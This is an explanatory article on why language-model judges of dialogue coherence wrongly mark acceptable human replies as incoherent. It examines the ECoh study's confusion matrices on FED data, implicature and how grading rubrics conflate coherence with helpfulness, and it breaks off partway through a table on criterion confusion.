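# Why LLM judges of dialogue mark human replies as incoherent, and whether different judges share the error

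## Dialogue coherence and the language models that judge it

A reply in a dialogue is coherent when it makes sense as a continuation of the conversation before it. Suppose one flatmate asks another, "Do you know when the last bus goes?" and the other replies, "No idea, I always cycle." Few listeners would find this odd, even though it doesn't help someone who needs a bus, because the reply addresses the question, contradicts nothing and explains why the speaker doesn't know. Researchers now use language models, called judges, for much of the grading of conversation, and a judge can wrongly mark a human reply like this one as incoherent when people accept it.

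The bus exchange separates three qualities that usually occur together. *Coherence* is whether a reply makes sense as a continuation of its context (the turns before it) without contradicting it. *Relevance* is whether the reply bears on what the other speaker has just said. *Helpfulness* is whether it gives the other speaker what they asked for or need. "No idea, I always cycle" is coherent and relevant but almost useless. "It goes at 23:40, I took it last night, and I've never once been on a bus here" is helpful because it gives the departure time, but incoherent because it contradicts itself.

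Papers differ on whether to separate coherence from relevance. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), a framework for testing judges in several languages, gives each its own label. Speakers are incoherent if they contradict themselves or say something that does not follow from earlier turns, and irrelevant if they bring in unrelated content. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *ECoh* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), treats an irrelevant reply as incoherent by definition. Under that rule, a speaker who abruptly changes the subject has said something incoherent, however natural the change sounds.

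### What a judge takes in and gives back

A judge can grade one reply at a time (turn level) or a whole conversation at once (dialogue level). *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, mostly uses turn-level grading. Three judge models each see the conversation so far, the complete reply and one criterion, and answer yes or no. *ToolTurns* (2026) uses dialogue-level grading. Its judge reads an entire conversation and scores five qualities on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, with a separate model call for each quality. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) also uses a dialogue-level prompt, but the judge gives only a 0 or 1 for coherence. The prompt's example of incoherence is a speaker who is flying to London for the first time and later mentions an earlier visit.

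A wrongly rejected human reply shows up clearly only when judges grade each turn separately, because a verdict of "incoherent" on a twelve-turn conversation does not identify the turn that caused it. Studies also differ in the level at which they grade. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) compared 30 models as graders. They asked about relevance for each turn, but about coherence only for whole dialogues.

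At the turn level the task has a compact statement:

f(context, reply) → {0, 1}

where 1 means coherent and 0 incoherent. In *ECoh*, Mendonça and colleagues reach this form by cutting down a more general one, f(c, k, r, h) → s, in which c is the context, h the reply under test, k any outside knowledge, r one or more reference replies that somebody has already approved, and s a score. They drop k and r. They also drop the middle of the scale, on the grounds that a reply neither coherent nor incoherent is mostly a matter of each rater's interpretation.

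For years, researchers evaluated dialogue systems mostly by comparing their replies with a reference reply. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences the two share. This method works poorly for conversation because very different replies can suit the same context. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speaker who suggests seeing a film. In the reference reply, the other speaker declines and proposes something active. A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", fits just as well but would score zero. In the paper's data, word-overlap scores correlated weakly with human ratings on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system.

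Researchers then trained smaller networks that needed no reference, typically by having them distinguish the real next turn from a random one, and from about 2023 they began prompting large language models instead. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced this change across 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a language-model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, slightly more than the 43% that used human evaluation. About 95% of the papers use automatic metrics, and BLEU is still the most common one in papers on dialogue generation, so judges have supplemented the older metrics more than replaced them.

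A *prompted* judge is a general-purpose model that gets instructions and no further training for the task. With open models, Zhang and colleagues supply the context, the reply and a question such as "Is the response relevant to the context?" They then look at the probabilities the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" as its answer, and compute

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which a cut-off of 0.5 converts to a 1. For commercial models whose probabilities they could not obtain, the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 5 five times and took the average. *SKG-Eval* (2026) also includes a coherence prompt that asks for a rating, allowing only a single integer from 1 to 5. Someone still has to set a pass mark for these ratings, and raising it from 3 to 4 can change a reply from coherent to incoherent even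 though the judge's output stays the same.

A *fine-tuned* judge is the same sort of model, trained further on many graded examples until it produces verdicts in a fixed form. The ECoh evaluator reads the context and the reply, writes a short reason, and ends with "The answer is Yes" or "The answer is No". The reason comes first because a language model generates text from left to right, so the verdict can, in theory, draw on the reasoning before it.

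### Counting the errors

Take 100 replies, invented for the purpose, that both human raters and a judge have graded. The raters accept 80 and reject 20. Setting their verdicts against the judge's gives a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Judge: coherent | Judge: incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Raters reject | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

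The 12 replies that raters accept and the judge marks incoherent are *false rejections*. The 5 that raters reject and the judge marks coherent are *false acceptances*. Papers usually call the first false negatives and the second false positives, but those names depend on what counts as the positive. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues treat a detected fault as the positive, so false rejections appear as false positives in their tables.

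This judge agrees with the raters on 83 of 100 replies, but it rejects 12 of the 80 good ones (15%). Those 12 make up 44% of the 27 replies it rejects. A judge that called every reply coherent would agree with the raters on 80 replies and never reject a good one, but it would be useless because it would never identify an incoherent reply. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of how often a judge rejects good replies, which is the error that matters here.

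Two other statistics turn up constantly in this literature. *Correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no such relation) to 1. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, the agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.73 (both accept) plus 0.20 × 0.27 (both reject), or 0.638. Kappa is then (0.83 − 0.638) / (1 − 0.638), or about 0.53. The judge that accepts every reply has a kappa of 0.

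Correlation ignores the general level of the scores, so it can't detect false rejections caused by a judge's overall harshness. A judge that marks every reply one point lower than the raters do correlates with them perfectly, but still pushes borderline replies below a fixed pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges, found that a high correlation did not guarantee human-like grading, and used kappa as a second test. Kappa does reflect harshness, but it combines false rejections and false acceptances into one number, so only the full table of judge and human verdicts shows whether the disagreements are mostly false rejections.

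### The human standard

Everything in that table depends on the raters' judgments, which can't be checked against an answer key. A reply makes sense if it makes sense to people following the conversation, so researchers treat human ratings as the standard. Zhang and colleagues describe human evaluation as the most reliable method available, but also as expensive and hard to reproduce.

The most useful study of how people rate human replies is *Is this Dialogue Coherent?* (Cervone and Riccardi, 2020), which presents the Switchboard Coherence corpus. The corpus draws on transcripts of Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which pairs of people talked about a set topic. Interruptions, overlaps and sudden changes of subject were left in. Cervone and Riccardi cut the calls off at 1,000 points and assembled seven candidates for each next turn: the one the speaker really said,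 three from later in the same call, and three from other calls. The context ran from one to ten turns. Five crowd workers rated each candidate 1 (not coherent), 2 (not sure it fits) or 3 (coherent). The instructions asked only how much a candidate made sense as the next natural turn, because Cervone and Riccardi wanted to capture the raters' general sense of coherence rather than impose their own theory of it.

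Raters gave real next turns an average score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for substitutes from the same call and 1.4 for substitutes from other calls. So people generally do recognise a real continuation, by a wide margin. But the real turns averaged less than 3 because some looked doubtful to raters reading the conversation, even though the listener on the call had carried on talking. A judge's rejection of a real turn therefore counts as a false rejection only when raters have accepted that turn.

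One set of candidates shows how generous raters can be about relevance. A caller has just been told that people from Iowa must be "artsy crafty", and has replied that they are really from California, and before that Utah. One candidate for the next turn ignores this reply, says "Anyway, we are supposed to be talking about crafts", and asks about hobbies. Raters gave it 2.6, the same as the average real turn and above "Right" and "Uh-huh", which got 2.2 each. The candidate does pick up an earlier remark and the purpose of the call, and the raters evidently took these into account.

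Cervone and Riccardi first had two colleagues with linguistics training rate 150 contexts. The two agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.657, a measure that counts a gap between 1 and 3 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. The crowd workers' agreement with these colleagues averaged 0.659, which is slightly inflated because only workers who scored above 0.4 with both colleagues were admitted. In the main rating work, each worker's scores correlated with the average of the others at 0.723, with batches ranging from 0.580 to 0.835. This is solid agreement for raters who were given no definition of coherence. Sensible people still differ on many individual replies, though, and a judge that sides with the minority on one of those has not made much of a mistake.

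Other experiments find that raters do not always prefer the real turn. *Do dialogue representations align with perception?* (Wallbridge, Bell and Lai, 2023) also used Switchboard transcripts, with ten candidate turns for each of ten contexts. Raters scored the real turn highest in seven contexts. In the other three it came second, once each to "mhm", "yeah" and a question that changed the subject. Ten contexts is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that replies that fit almost anywhere look safer to readers than the specific thing somebody said.

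Raters' knowledge also affects their judgments. In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) asked people to pick the real next turn out of five, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paid participants without special knowledge were right 66% of the time for film dialogue, 74% for Twitter and 53% for Ubuntu chat. Eight volunteers with computer science training reached 84% on the Ubuntu questions. A rater who cannot follow the jargon may mark a good reply as incoherent, and a judge that accepts the reply would then be counted as wrong in the table. The film result probably has a different cause. Lowe and colleagues attribute it to short, generic lines and the missing picture, which would have supplied some of the context.

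Agreement looks higher in more recent work. The annotators for *MEDAL*, most of whom had professional training in linguistics, agreed with one another in over 89% of cases on average, but less often on subjective labels such as repetitiveness. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), which has a judge grade whole spoken conversations, five human experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time. However, these raw percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions about research papers, but the kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51.

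In that study, Mei and colleagues examined how researchers report human evaluation of long generated texts, including dialogue. Only about half of the papers they analysed gave the guidelines that raters had followed. Without those guidelines, a reader cannot tell whether "coherent" meant free of contradiction, on topic or useful, and the flatmate's answer about the bus has some of these qualities but not others. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of papers from 2025 explicitly checked a language-model judge against human evaluation, so few published uses of a judge include the comparison needed for a confusion matrix.

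## How the ECoh study found judges rejecting human replies

The claim that judges wrongly reject human replies comes from a short error analysis in *ECoh*, which Mendonça and colleagues presented at a dialogue conference in Kyoto in September 2024. They wanted a small, open, multilingual judge to replace GPT-4, which researchers could use only through a paid service and could not inspect. They found the false rejections while reviewing their new judge's mistakes.

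### High scores on machine-written replies

ECoh is a family of judges that Mendonça and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen1.5-Chat, a series of openly available chat models from Alibaba. They used models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and went no larger in order to limit computation. Each size has an English version ("en") and a multilingual version ("ml") that was also trained on German, Italian and Chinese. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote the coherent and incoherent training replies, with a brief explanation of each, so the researchers call it the teacher.

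The judge answers the question "Given the context, is the response Coherent?" In one example, a customer has bought a dress a size too large and asks the shop to exchange it. The shop assistant replies that this is great to hear and hopes the dress fits perfectly. The 4-billion-parameter ECoh model wrote that the reply does not acknowledge the request, and answered No.

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote one coherent and one incoherent reply to each context. The researchers scored the judges with F1, a measure that penalises both kinds of error. For the coherent replies it is

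F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections).

The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives an F1 for the incoherent replies. The published scores appear to be the average of the two F1s, because a judge that always answers Yes gets .333. Such a judge would have an F1 of .667 for the coherent half of the test and 0 for the incoherent half.

The smallest multilingual ECoh model scored .945, higher than its teacher's .910. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a larger model from the same series without ECoh training, scored .890. The best ECoh model, with 4 billion parameters, scored .975. Two older metrics trained to tell real next turns from random ones scored only .430 and .500, because the incoherent replies in this test stay on topic.

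A second test used contexts from PersonaChat, a collection of chats between people playing assigned characters, and added French, which was not in ECoh's fine-tuning data. The largest multilingual ECoh model still scored .970, against .880 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. ECoh therefore performed well on unfamiliar conversations and an unfamiliar language, but a language model had again written every reply.

### Lower scores on turns that people had rated

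Mendonça and colleagues tested ECoh on other kinds of reply using the FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog) dataset. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) built this dataset in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* from conversations released by the developers of Meena, a Google chatbot. A person talks to Meena in 40 of the conversations and to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, in 44. In the other 40, two people talk to each other, with one of them in the chatbot's role.

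Mehri and Eskenazi took three turns from each conversation, 372 in total, all from the chatbot or the person in its role. Five crowd workers rated each turn without knowing whether a chatbot or a person had written it. They answered No, Somewhat or Yes to questions such as whether the reply was relevant, correct, specific and fluently written, and gave an overall score on a five-point scale. FED has coherence ratings only for whole conversations, so Mendonça and colleagues used the relevance ratings for single turns instead.

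The correlations with human judgment were far lower than on the synthetic test:

| Judge | Correlation on the synthetic test | Correlation with relevance ratings on FED |
|---|---|---|
| ECoh-0.5B-ml | .89 | .17 |
| ECoh-1.8B-en | .82 | .29 |
| ECoh-4B-ml | .95 | .27 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .83 | .40 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | .79 | .33 |
| UniEval (older metric) | .33 | .25 |
| NSP-RoBERTa (older metric) | .17 | .25 |

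ECoh lost its advantage over its teacher and nearly all of its advantage over the older metrics. GPT-4, which the researchers also tried as a judge on FED, did best at .51. For comparison, each human rater's relevance scores correlated with the average of the other raters' scores at about .75.

Mendonça and colleagues attribute the older metrics' recovery mainly to Meena and Mitsuku, which they consider more likely to give irrelevant or vague replies like those that random selection produces. The relevance ratings reported by Mehri and Eskenazi fit poorly with that explanation. On a scale from 1 to 3, Meena averaged 2.88 and Mitsuku 2.80, both above the 2.74 for people.

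Workers also rated single human turns slightly lower than the chatbots' for correctness and fluency. Yet when the same workers rated whole conversations, people scored highest on every quality, with 2.94 for coherence against 2.88 for Meena and 2.20 for Mitsuku. Even human raters evidently underrate human speakers when they judge a single turn in isolation.

### Most of the rejections were false

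ECoh answers Yes or No, so Mendonça and colleagues converted the FED ratings to the same form and published confusion matrices for three judges. People accepted 325 of the turns and rejected 50. The total, 375, is three more than Mehri and Eskenazi's count, for unclear reasons. The rates, agreement and kappa below are calculated from the counts in the published matrices.

| | ECoh-1.8B-en | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat |
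|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and judge both accept | 242 | 196 | 153 |
| False rejections | 83 | 129 | 172 |
| False acceptances | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Raters and judge both reject | 33 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of accepted turns that the judge rejects | 25.5% | 39.7% | 52.9% |
| Share of rejected turns that the judge accepts | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| Agreement with raters | 73.3% | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

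All three judges were much harsher than the raters. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rejected more than half of the turns that the raters had accepted. The raters had accepted 72% of the turns that ECoh rejected, 74% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected and 79% of those that Qwen rejected. A judge that accepted every turn would have agreed with the raters on 86.7% of turns, more than any of the three did.

ECoh made the fewest false rejections mainly because it was more lenient. It also accepted 17 of the 50 turns that people had rejected, while the other two judges accepted 5 each. Its kappa is almost the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, so the extra leniency barely changed how well it told good turns from bad ones. The false acceptance rates are rough, since a single turn out of 50 moves them by two percentage points.

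The correlation falls partly because raters rejected only 13% of the turns in FED, while half of the replies in the synthetic test are incoherent. The same error rates produce a lower correlation when one group is so small. The counts for ECoh-1.8B-en on FED give a correlation of about 0.30. With equal numbers of good and bad replies, the same error rates would give about 0.41, still well below the 0.92 this model reached on the English part of the synthetic test.

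### The reply about code refactoring

The confusion matrices show that the judges rejected many acceptable turns but don't identify which ones. Mendonça and colleagues examined ECoh's errors on FED and the PersonaChat test and found that it sometimes marked human replies as incoherent when the replies were not "helpful" or did not directly respond to the context. They print one example, which they describe as cherry-picked.

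In one dialogue, two people exchange greetings, and one asks what the other is doing. The other says they are "code refactoring", which means reorganising a program's code without changing what the program does. The first person says they are relaxing at work and asks what code refactoring is. The other replies, "good question. I don't even know what I am doing". ECoh-1.8B-ml wrote that this contradicts the speaker's earlier statement about code refactoring, and answered No.

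Most readers would take the reply as a joke. People who write software often claim not to know what they are doing, and the speaker is making fun of themselves without denying that they are refactoring code. But the reply doesn't answer the question, so it is unhelpful in the same way as the flatmate's answer about the bus.

The raters gave the reply an average of 1.6 for relevance. Mendonça and colleagues count the rejection as an error, so the scale must run from 0 for No to 2 for Yes. With five raters, an average of 1.6 means either three Yes and two Somewhat or four Yes and one No, so a majority found the reply relevant. Mehri and Eskenazi's averages use a scale from 1 to 3, on which the reply would score 2.6, a little below the average human turn.

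Mendonça and colleagues believe adding some coherent human replies from DailyDialog++, an existing dataset, to the training data could reduce the problem. They also report "similar issues" with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen, and conclude that the error is common to many current judges. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat made the most false rejections despite having no ECoh training, so ECoh training can't be the only cause.

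The three judges are closely related, however, because ECoh is a Qwen model fine-tuned on GPT-3.5-Turbo's output. This makes them a poor sample of judges in general. Mendonça and colleagues give no examples or count of human replies that either of the other two judges rejected. They also don't report whether the judges rejected the same replies, which the judges would have to do to share the error.

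### Whether human replies were the problem

The 83 false rejections are drawn from all the turns the raters accepted, including those by Meena and Mitsuku. Mendonça and colleagues do not break the figure down by speaker, so we can't tell how many of the 83 were human replies. Only about 120 of the turns in FED came from people, so some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 129 false rejections, and around 50 or more of Qwen's 172, must have been chatbot replies.

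If false rejections fell evenly on all speakers, about a third of them would be human turns, or roughly 27 for ECoh, 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 55 for Qwen. The actual numbers would have to be clearly higher to show that judges wrongly reject human replies more often than others, but the published counts aren't broken down by speaker, so the numbers could be higher or lower. The breakdown would be easy to produce, because Mehri and Eskenazi knew which speaker produced each turn, and anyone can download and run the smallest ECoh model from Hugging Face's *ECoh-0.5B* page.

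The judges may instead have rejected replies for a casual style that people shared with the older chatbots. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, by the same three researchers, includes an example from FED. Someone who chats with clients online is asked what kind of service they provide, and Mitsuku replies, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 gave this reply 2 out of 5 for relevance. It gave 5 to the replies of two newer chatbots that described the service directly in the same conversation. Judges that mark down short, indirect answers would wrongly reject replies from both people and Mitsuku.

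The human standard in the matrices is also imperfect, because a reply can be relevant and still contradict an earlier turn. If a judge rejected such a reply for the contradiction, the matrix would wrongly count it as a false rejection. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the vast majority of relevant replies in FED were also coherent. They give no figure, but if they are right, such cases can explain only a small part of the 83 to 172 false rejections.

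To turn ratings into a yes or no, Mendonça and colleagues say they counted a reply as relevant when most annotators had rated it *fluent*. They may have meant "relevant". If they used fluency, the matrices compare the judges' verdicts on coherence with human opinions on whether the reply was well written. A grammatical reply that ignored the conversation would then count as acceptable, and a judge that rightly rejected it would be marked wrong. The average ratings don't show which rating they used, because fluency and relevance both average about 2.8 out of 3 across FED.

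The refactoring example doesn't depend on this rule, because its relevance rating is printed beside it. But it only loosely fits Mendonça and colleagues' diagnosis that the judge penalises unhelpful and indirect replies, because ECoh's stated reason was a contradiction. A judge that took the joke literally would give that reason even if it had no preference for helpful replies.

The same model made this kind of mistake on a machine-written reply. In an Italian conversation from the synthetic test, two people are enjoying the sun, and one says they think they had heatstroke but feel very relaxed. The other suggests finding some shade or going indoors and asks how they feel now. A helpful speaker would say this, but ECoh-1.8B-ml rejected the reply because it supposedly contradicted the remark about feeling relaxed. Mendonça and colleagues attribute this error to the weak common sense of small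 models, which could also explain the refactoring error.

The written explanation is also not a reliable record of what produced the verdict. ECoh generates the explanation before the verdict, but the researchers did not test whether the verdict depends on it. GPT-4 gave ECoh-1.8B-ml's explanations an average grade of 4.24 out of 5 on the synthetic test and 3.50 on FED. ECoh also generates its text partly at random, so a second run on the same reply could produce a different explanation and even the opposite verdict.

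LLM judges also disagree with people about dialogue written by models. For *On the Benchmarking of LLMs*, Mendonça and colleagues had three annotators from their own laboratory rate 100 conversations from SODA, a collection written by GPT-3.5. The annotators largely agreed about coherence, with a correlation of 0.70 between each one's ratings and the average. Ratings from eight combinations of model and prompt, including three with GPT-4, correlated with the annotators' verdicts at only 0.12 to 0.27. Most of the conversations were coherent, which lowers these correlations as it does on FED. Still, because judges disagreed with people here too, the low correlations on FED don't by themselves show that the human speakers caused the disagreement.

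The ECoh study shows that, if the yes-or-no rule was sound, three judges rejected between a quarter and a half of the turns that human raters had accepted. At least one of the rejected replies was a human joke that raters found relevant, and the researchers who read the errors saw enough similar cases to call them a pattern. Their reading deserves some weight because they looked at the individual replies, which the published counts don't separate.

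### What later studies tested instead

The later studies closest to ECoh do not repeat the test on human replies. For *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues generated 38,400 conversations in six languages, with language models playing both the user and the chatbot. This suits finding faults in current chatbots, but it leaves out casual human turns like the one about refactoring.

*SKG-Eval* calls its coherence prompt "ECoh-style", though the wording is new. The prompt asks the judge whether an assistant's reply follows logically from the user's last message and whether it addresses what the user asked. The second condition makes helpfulness part of coherence, so a judge that marked down "good question. I don't even know what I am doing" would be following the prompt.

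*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) comes closer because it had both people and judges rate real human conversation, but they scored long stretches rather than single replies. The Switchboard Coherence corpus would allow a more direct test because Cervone and Riccardi collected coherence ratings for single human turns, and FED lacks such ratings.

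## Why a judge reads an unhelpful or indirect reply as incoherent

Judges may wrongly reject some replies because of their content. People often respond to a question without giving the information it asks for, so a judge has to work out what they mean before it can tell whether the reply makes sense. A judge that explains itself has to read the context, infer what the speaker means, apply the criterion, write a reason and give a verdict. A language model may not take the first three steps separately, but distinguishing all five helps to locate the error, because a mistake at any of them can lead to the same wrong No.

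The first step can fail when the judge doesn't receive the context it needs. The coherence prompt in *SKG-Eval* supplies only the user's latest message and the reply. The Switchboard candidate that began "Anyway, we are supposed to be talking about crafts" followed up on a remark made before the latest message, so a judge given this prompt could not detect the connection.

### What speakers mean beyond their words

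The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how listeners get from a speaker's words to the speaker's meaning. His *cooperative principle* is that speakers contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. More specific maxims follow from it, which are that speakers should say enough, say what they believe, be relevant and be clear. When a reply seems to break a maxim, listeners usually assume that the speaker is still cooperating and look for a meaning that would make the reply fit, rather than dismissing it as nonsense. Grice used the term *implicature* for a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating.

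Cooperation in this sense differs from helpfulness because it depends on the purpose of the conversation. Someone who calls a hotel wants a room, so an answer that doesn't help with the booking is a failure. Two friends chatting mostly want to enjoy each other's company, and a joke can do that as well as an answer. A speaker can also refuse to answer, which is unhelpful but easy to follow.

In the first of three invented exchanges, one friend asks whether the other is coming to the pub on Saturday night, and the other says, "I've got a train at six on Sunday morning." The reply doesn't mention the pub, but the listener assumes it is relevant, knows that people like to sleep before an early train, and concludes that the answer is probably no. A judge that relies only on the literal words misses the connection between the pub and the train.

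In the second example, a colleague asks how the marathon training is going, and the runner replies, "Great, I ran for a bus on Tuesday." Running for a bus isn't marathon training, so the listener takes "great" as self-mockery and understands that the training has barely started. If the runner had admitted earlier to skipping every run that month, a literal reader would see a contradiction where most people would see a recurring joke.

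In the third, someone asks how a job interview went, and the reply is "Is there any tea left?" The listener may infer that the interview went badly, that the speaker would rather not discuss it, or that the speaker wants tea. The change of subject makes sense on any of these readings, but raters could reasonably disagree about it because the same words could also come from someone who hadn't heard the question.

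Speakers can also take back an implicature without contradicting themselves. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bo asks a friend, Aya, if there is anything Bo can help with. Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now, which withdraws the suggestion without making the first sentence any less true.

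The researchers define this in terms of a probability, G, that the speakers share a belief b, given the context c and what someone has said. An utterance u implicates b when

G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u),

and a later utterance v cancels the implicature when

G(b | c, u, v) < G(b | c, u).

Suppose the probability that Cai needs Bo to buy drinks is 0.85 after Aya's first remark and 0.30 after the second. Both conditions hold, and Aya has not contradicted anything. The "code refactoring" joke works the same way, since saying what you are working on only implies that you understand it. A judge that treats implications as statements will find contradictions in replies like these.

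### How well models infer implied meanings

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) describes several early studies, including one by Ruis and colleagues in 2022, which found that models often struggled when meaning depended on unspoken conversational norms. Models have improved since then, but their scores depend heavily on where the test conversations come from.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested models on 144 short exchanges from existing datasets and 50 passages from real Switchboard telephone calls. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play there, and then cancels the suggestion by saying that the house is taking up their time. The models had to say whether the implied belief was true or false. On the passages from the calls, they struggled to do better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

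Fifty passages is a small sample, but telephone conversations are more like the casual human replies being judged than the short exchanges are. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, did match people on simpler kinds of implicature, such as "some" suggesting "not all".

In a control experiment, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the context or the utterance, and models often still gave the right answer. The models evidently relied partly on which beliefs are generally plausible. This would work for the early train example, because people often decline invitations for that kind of reason. It would work less well for jokes, which tend to depend on the speaker saying something unexpected.

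Arai and Ren tested whether models could tell what a question meant when its wording stayed the same but the situation changed. In one situation, a timid guest asks a host who is sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", because the guest wants the window closed. Models had to choose the right meaning from five. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%, while twelve models scored between 45% (GPT-5 Nano) and 67% (OpenAI's o3). Arai and Ren chose these items partly because people had disagreed with a model's reading of them, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary questions. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

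Some of the mistakes came from reading too much into a remark rather than taking it literally. In one item, an older sibling sees a younger one struggling with heavy groceries and asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." A judge that reads too much into a reply can find a conflict with the context as easily as one that reads it too literally.

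Model size also seems to matter. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared five models and found that the larger ones interpreted indirect messages more as people do. The ECoh judges are small by current standards, so they may well miss implied meanings. But size can't be the main explanation for false rejections on FED, because Qwen1.5-7B-Chat rejected twice as many acceptable turns as an ECoh model about a quarter of its size.

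None of these researchers asked models to grade coherence. A judge might accept a reply as natural without identifying what the speaker meant. It might also interpret the reply correctly but reject it because of how its instructions define coherence.

### Rubrics that require an answer

Some rubrics (the written instructions for grading) include helpfulness in coherence. In the *SKG-Eval* prompt, for example, coherence includes whether the assistant's reply addresses the user's question. The paper's separate prompt for overall quality gives the lowest score to replies that are "unhelpful, off-topic, or incorrect", three faults that a coherence judge ought to distinguish. The human annotators in that study also considered "conversational usefulness", so a judge that marked down unhelpful replies would often have agreed with them. If the annotators had considered coherence alone, marking down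 a reply for being unhelpful would have been a false rejection.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studies how to steer a chatbot towards particular values and uses a judge to score coherence out of 100. The rubric lists "Complete non-response to the question" among the signs of a score below 25, alongside gibberish and endless repetition. But the judge must not mark a reply down for being dismissive, brief, wrong or unhelpful, and a single well-formed sentence can score 85 or more. The reply "Is there any tea left?" is both a well-formed sentence and a complete non-response, so the judge could justify a score below 25 or one above 85.

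This wording suits the study's purpose. Liscio and colleagues altered models' internal activity during text generation, and altering it too strongly made the text incoherent. In one condition, a Llama model's average coherence score dropped from 90.3 to 11.6. When an assistant responds to a question with something unrelated, it has probably malfunctioned.

People in conversation may not know the answer to a question, may not want to give it, or may think of something more interesting to say. A rubric for assistants penalises them for not doing an assistant's job, which they never took on. The labels can add to the problem. Both prompts describe the reply as an assistant's, so a researcher who inserts a human turn without changing the label is presenting it to the judge as an assistant's answer.

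An older definition of coherence leaves more room for unhelpful or indirect replies. For TopicalChat, a dataset of conversations about supplied facts, Mehri and Eskenazi defined coherence as whether a reply is a "valid continuation of the previous conversation", and a reply that dodges a question can be one. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt containing this definition with their own more detailed version. Their version tells the judge to consider whether the reply "directly addresses the preceding dialogue" and stays on topic, and it lists "failure to respond to the prior turn" as a reason for a lower score.

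The table below shows how a judge that understood all three invented replies would probably apply each wording. The verdicts are untested inferences from the rubrics.

| Coherence rubric | Early train | Running for a bus | Any tea left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat, original wording | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |
| Choi and colleagues, detailed wording | Unclear, because the reply is indirect | Probably accept | Reject |
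| *SKG-Eval* | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Liscio and colleagues | Accept | Accept | Could go either way |

Choi and colleagues tested whether more detailed wording made judges' ratings steadier when the prompt was altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Variation in coherence ratings fell from 0.14 to 0.10 for GPT-4o and from 0.25 to 0.14 for Llama 4 Maverick, but neither of the two Qwen3 judges became steadier. The researchers did not check whether the detailed wording brought the ratings closer to people's, and a judge can become more consistent by applying a narrower definition more strictly.

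ECoh's question, "Given the context, is the response Coherent?", doesn't require the response to answer anything, so the wording of the prompt alone can't explain its false rejections. The question also doesn't define coherence, which leaves the judge to apply its own idea of it, and that idea may include other qualities.

### Confusion between criteria

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether judges can keep such qualities apart. They had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, with each kind of damage aimed at a single quality. The texts were summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, not dialogue. A judge then scored the original and damaged versions on a five-point scale. If the judge could separate the qualities, damage to grammar would lower the grammar score and leave unrelated scores unchanged.

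GPT-3.5's coherence scores moved for the wrong reasons:

| Damage to the text | Average fall in the coherence score |
|---|---|
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.15 |
| Wrong linking words, such as a misplaced "therefore" | 0.05 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.91 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.09 |

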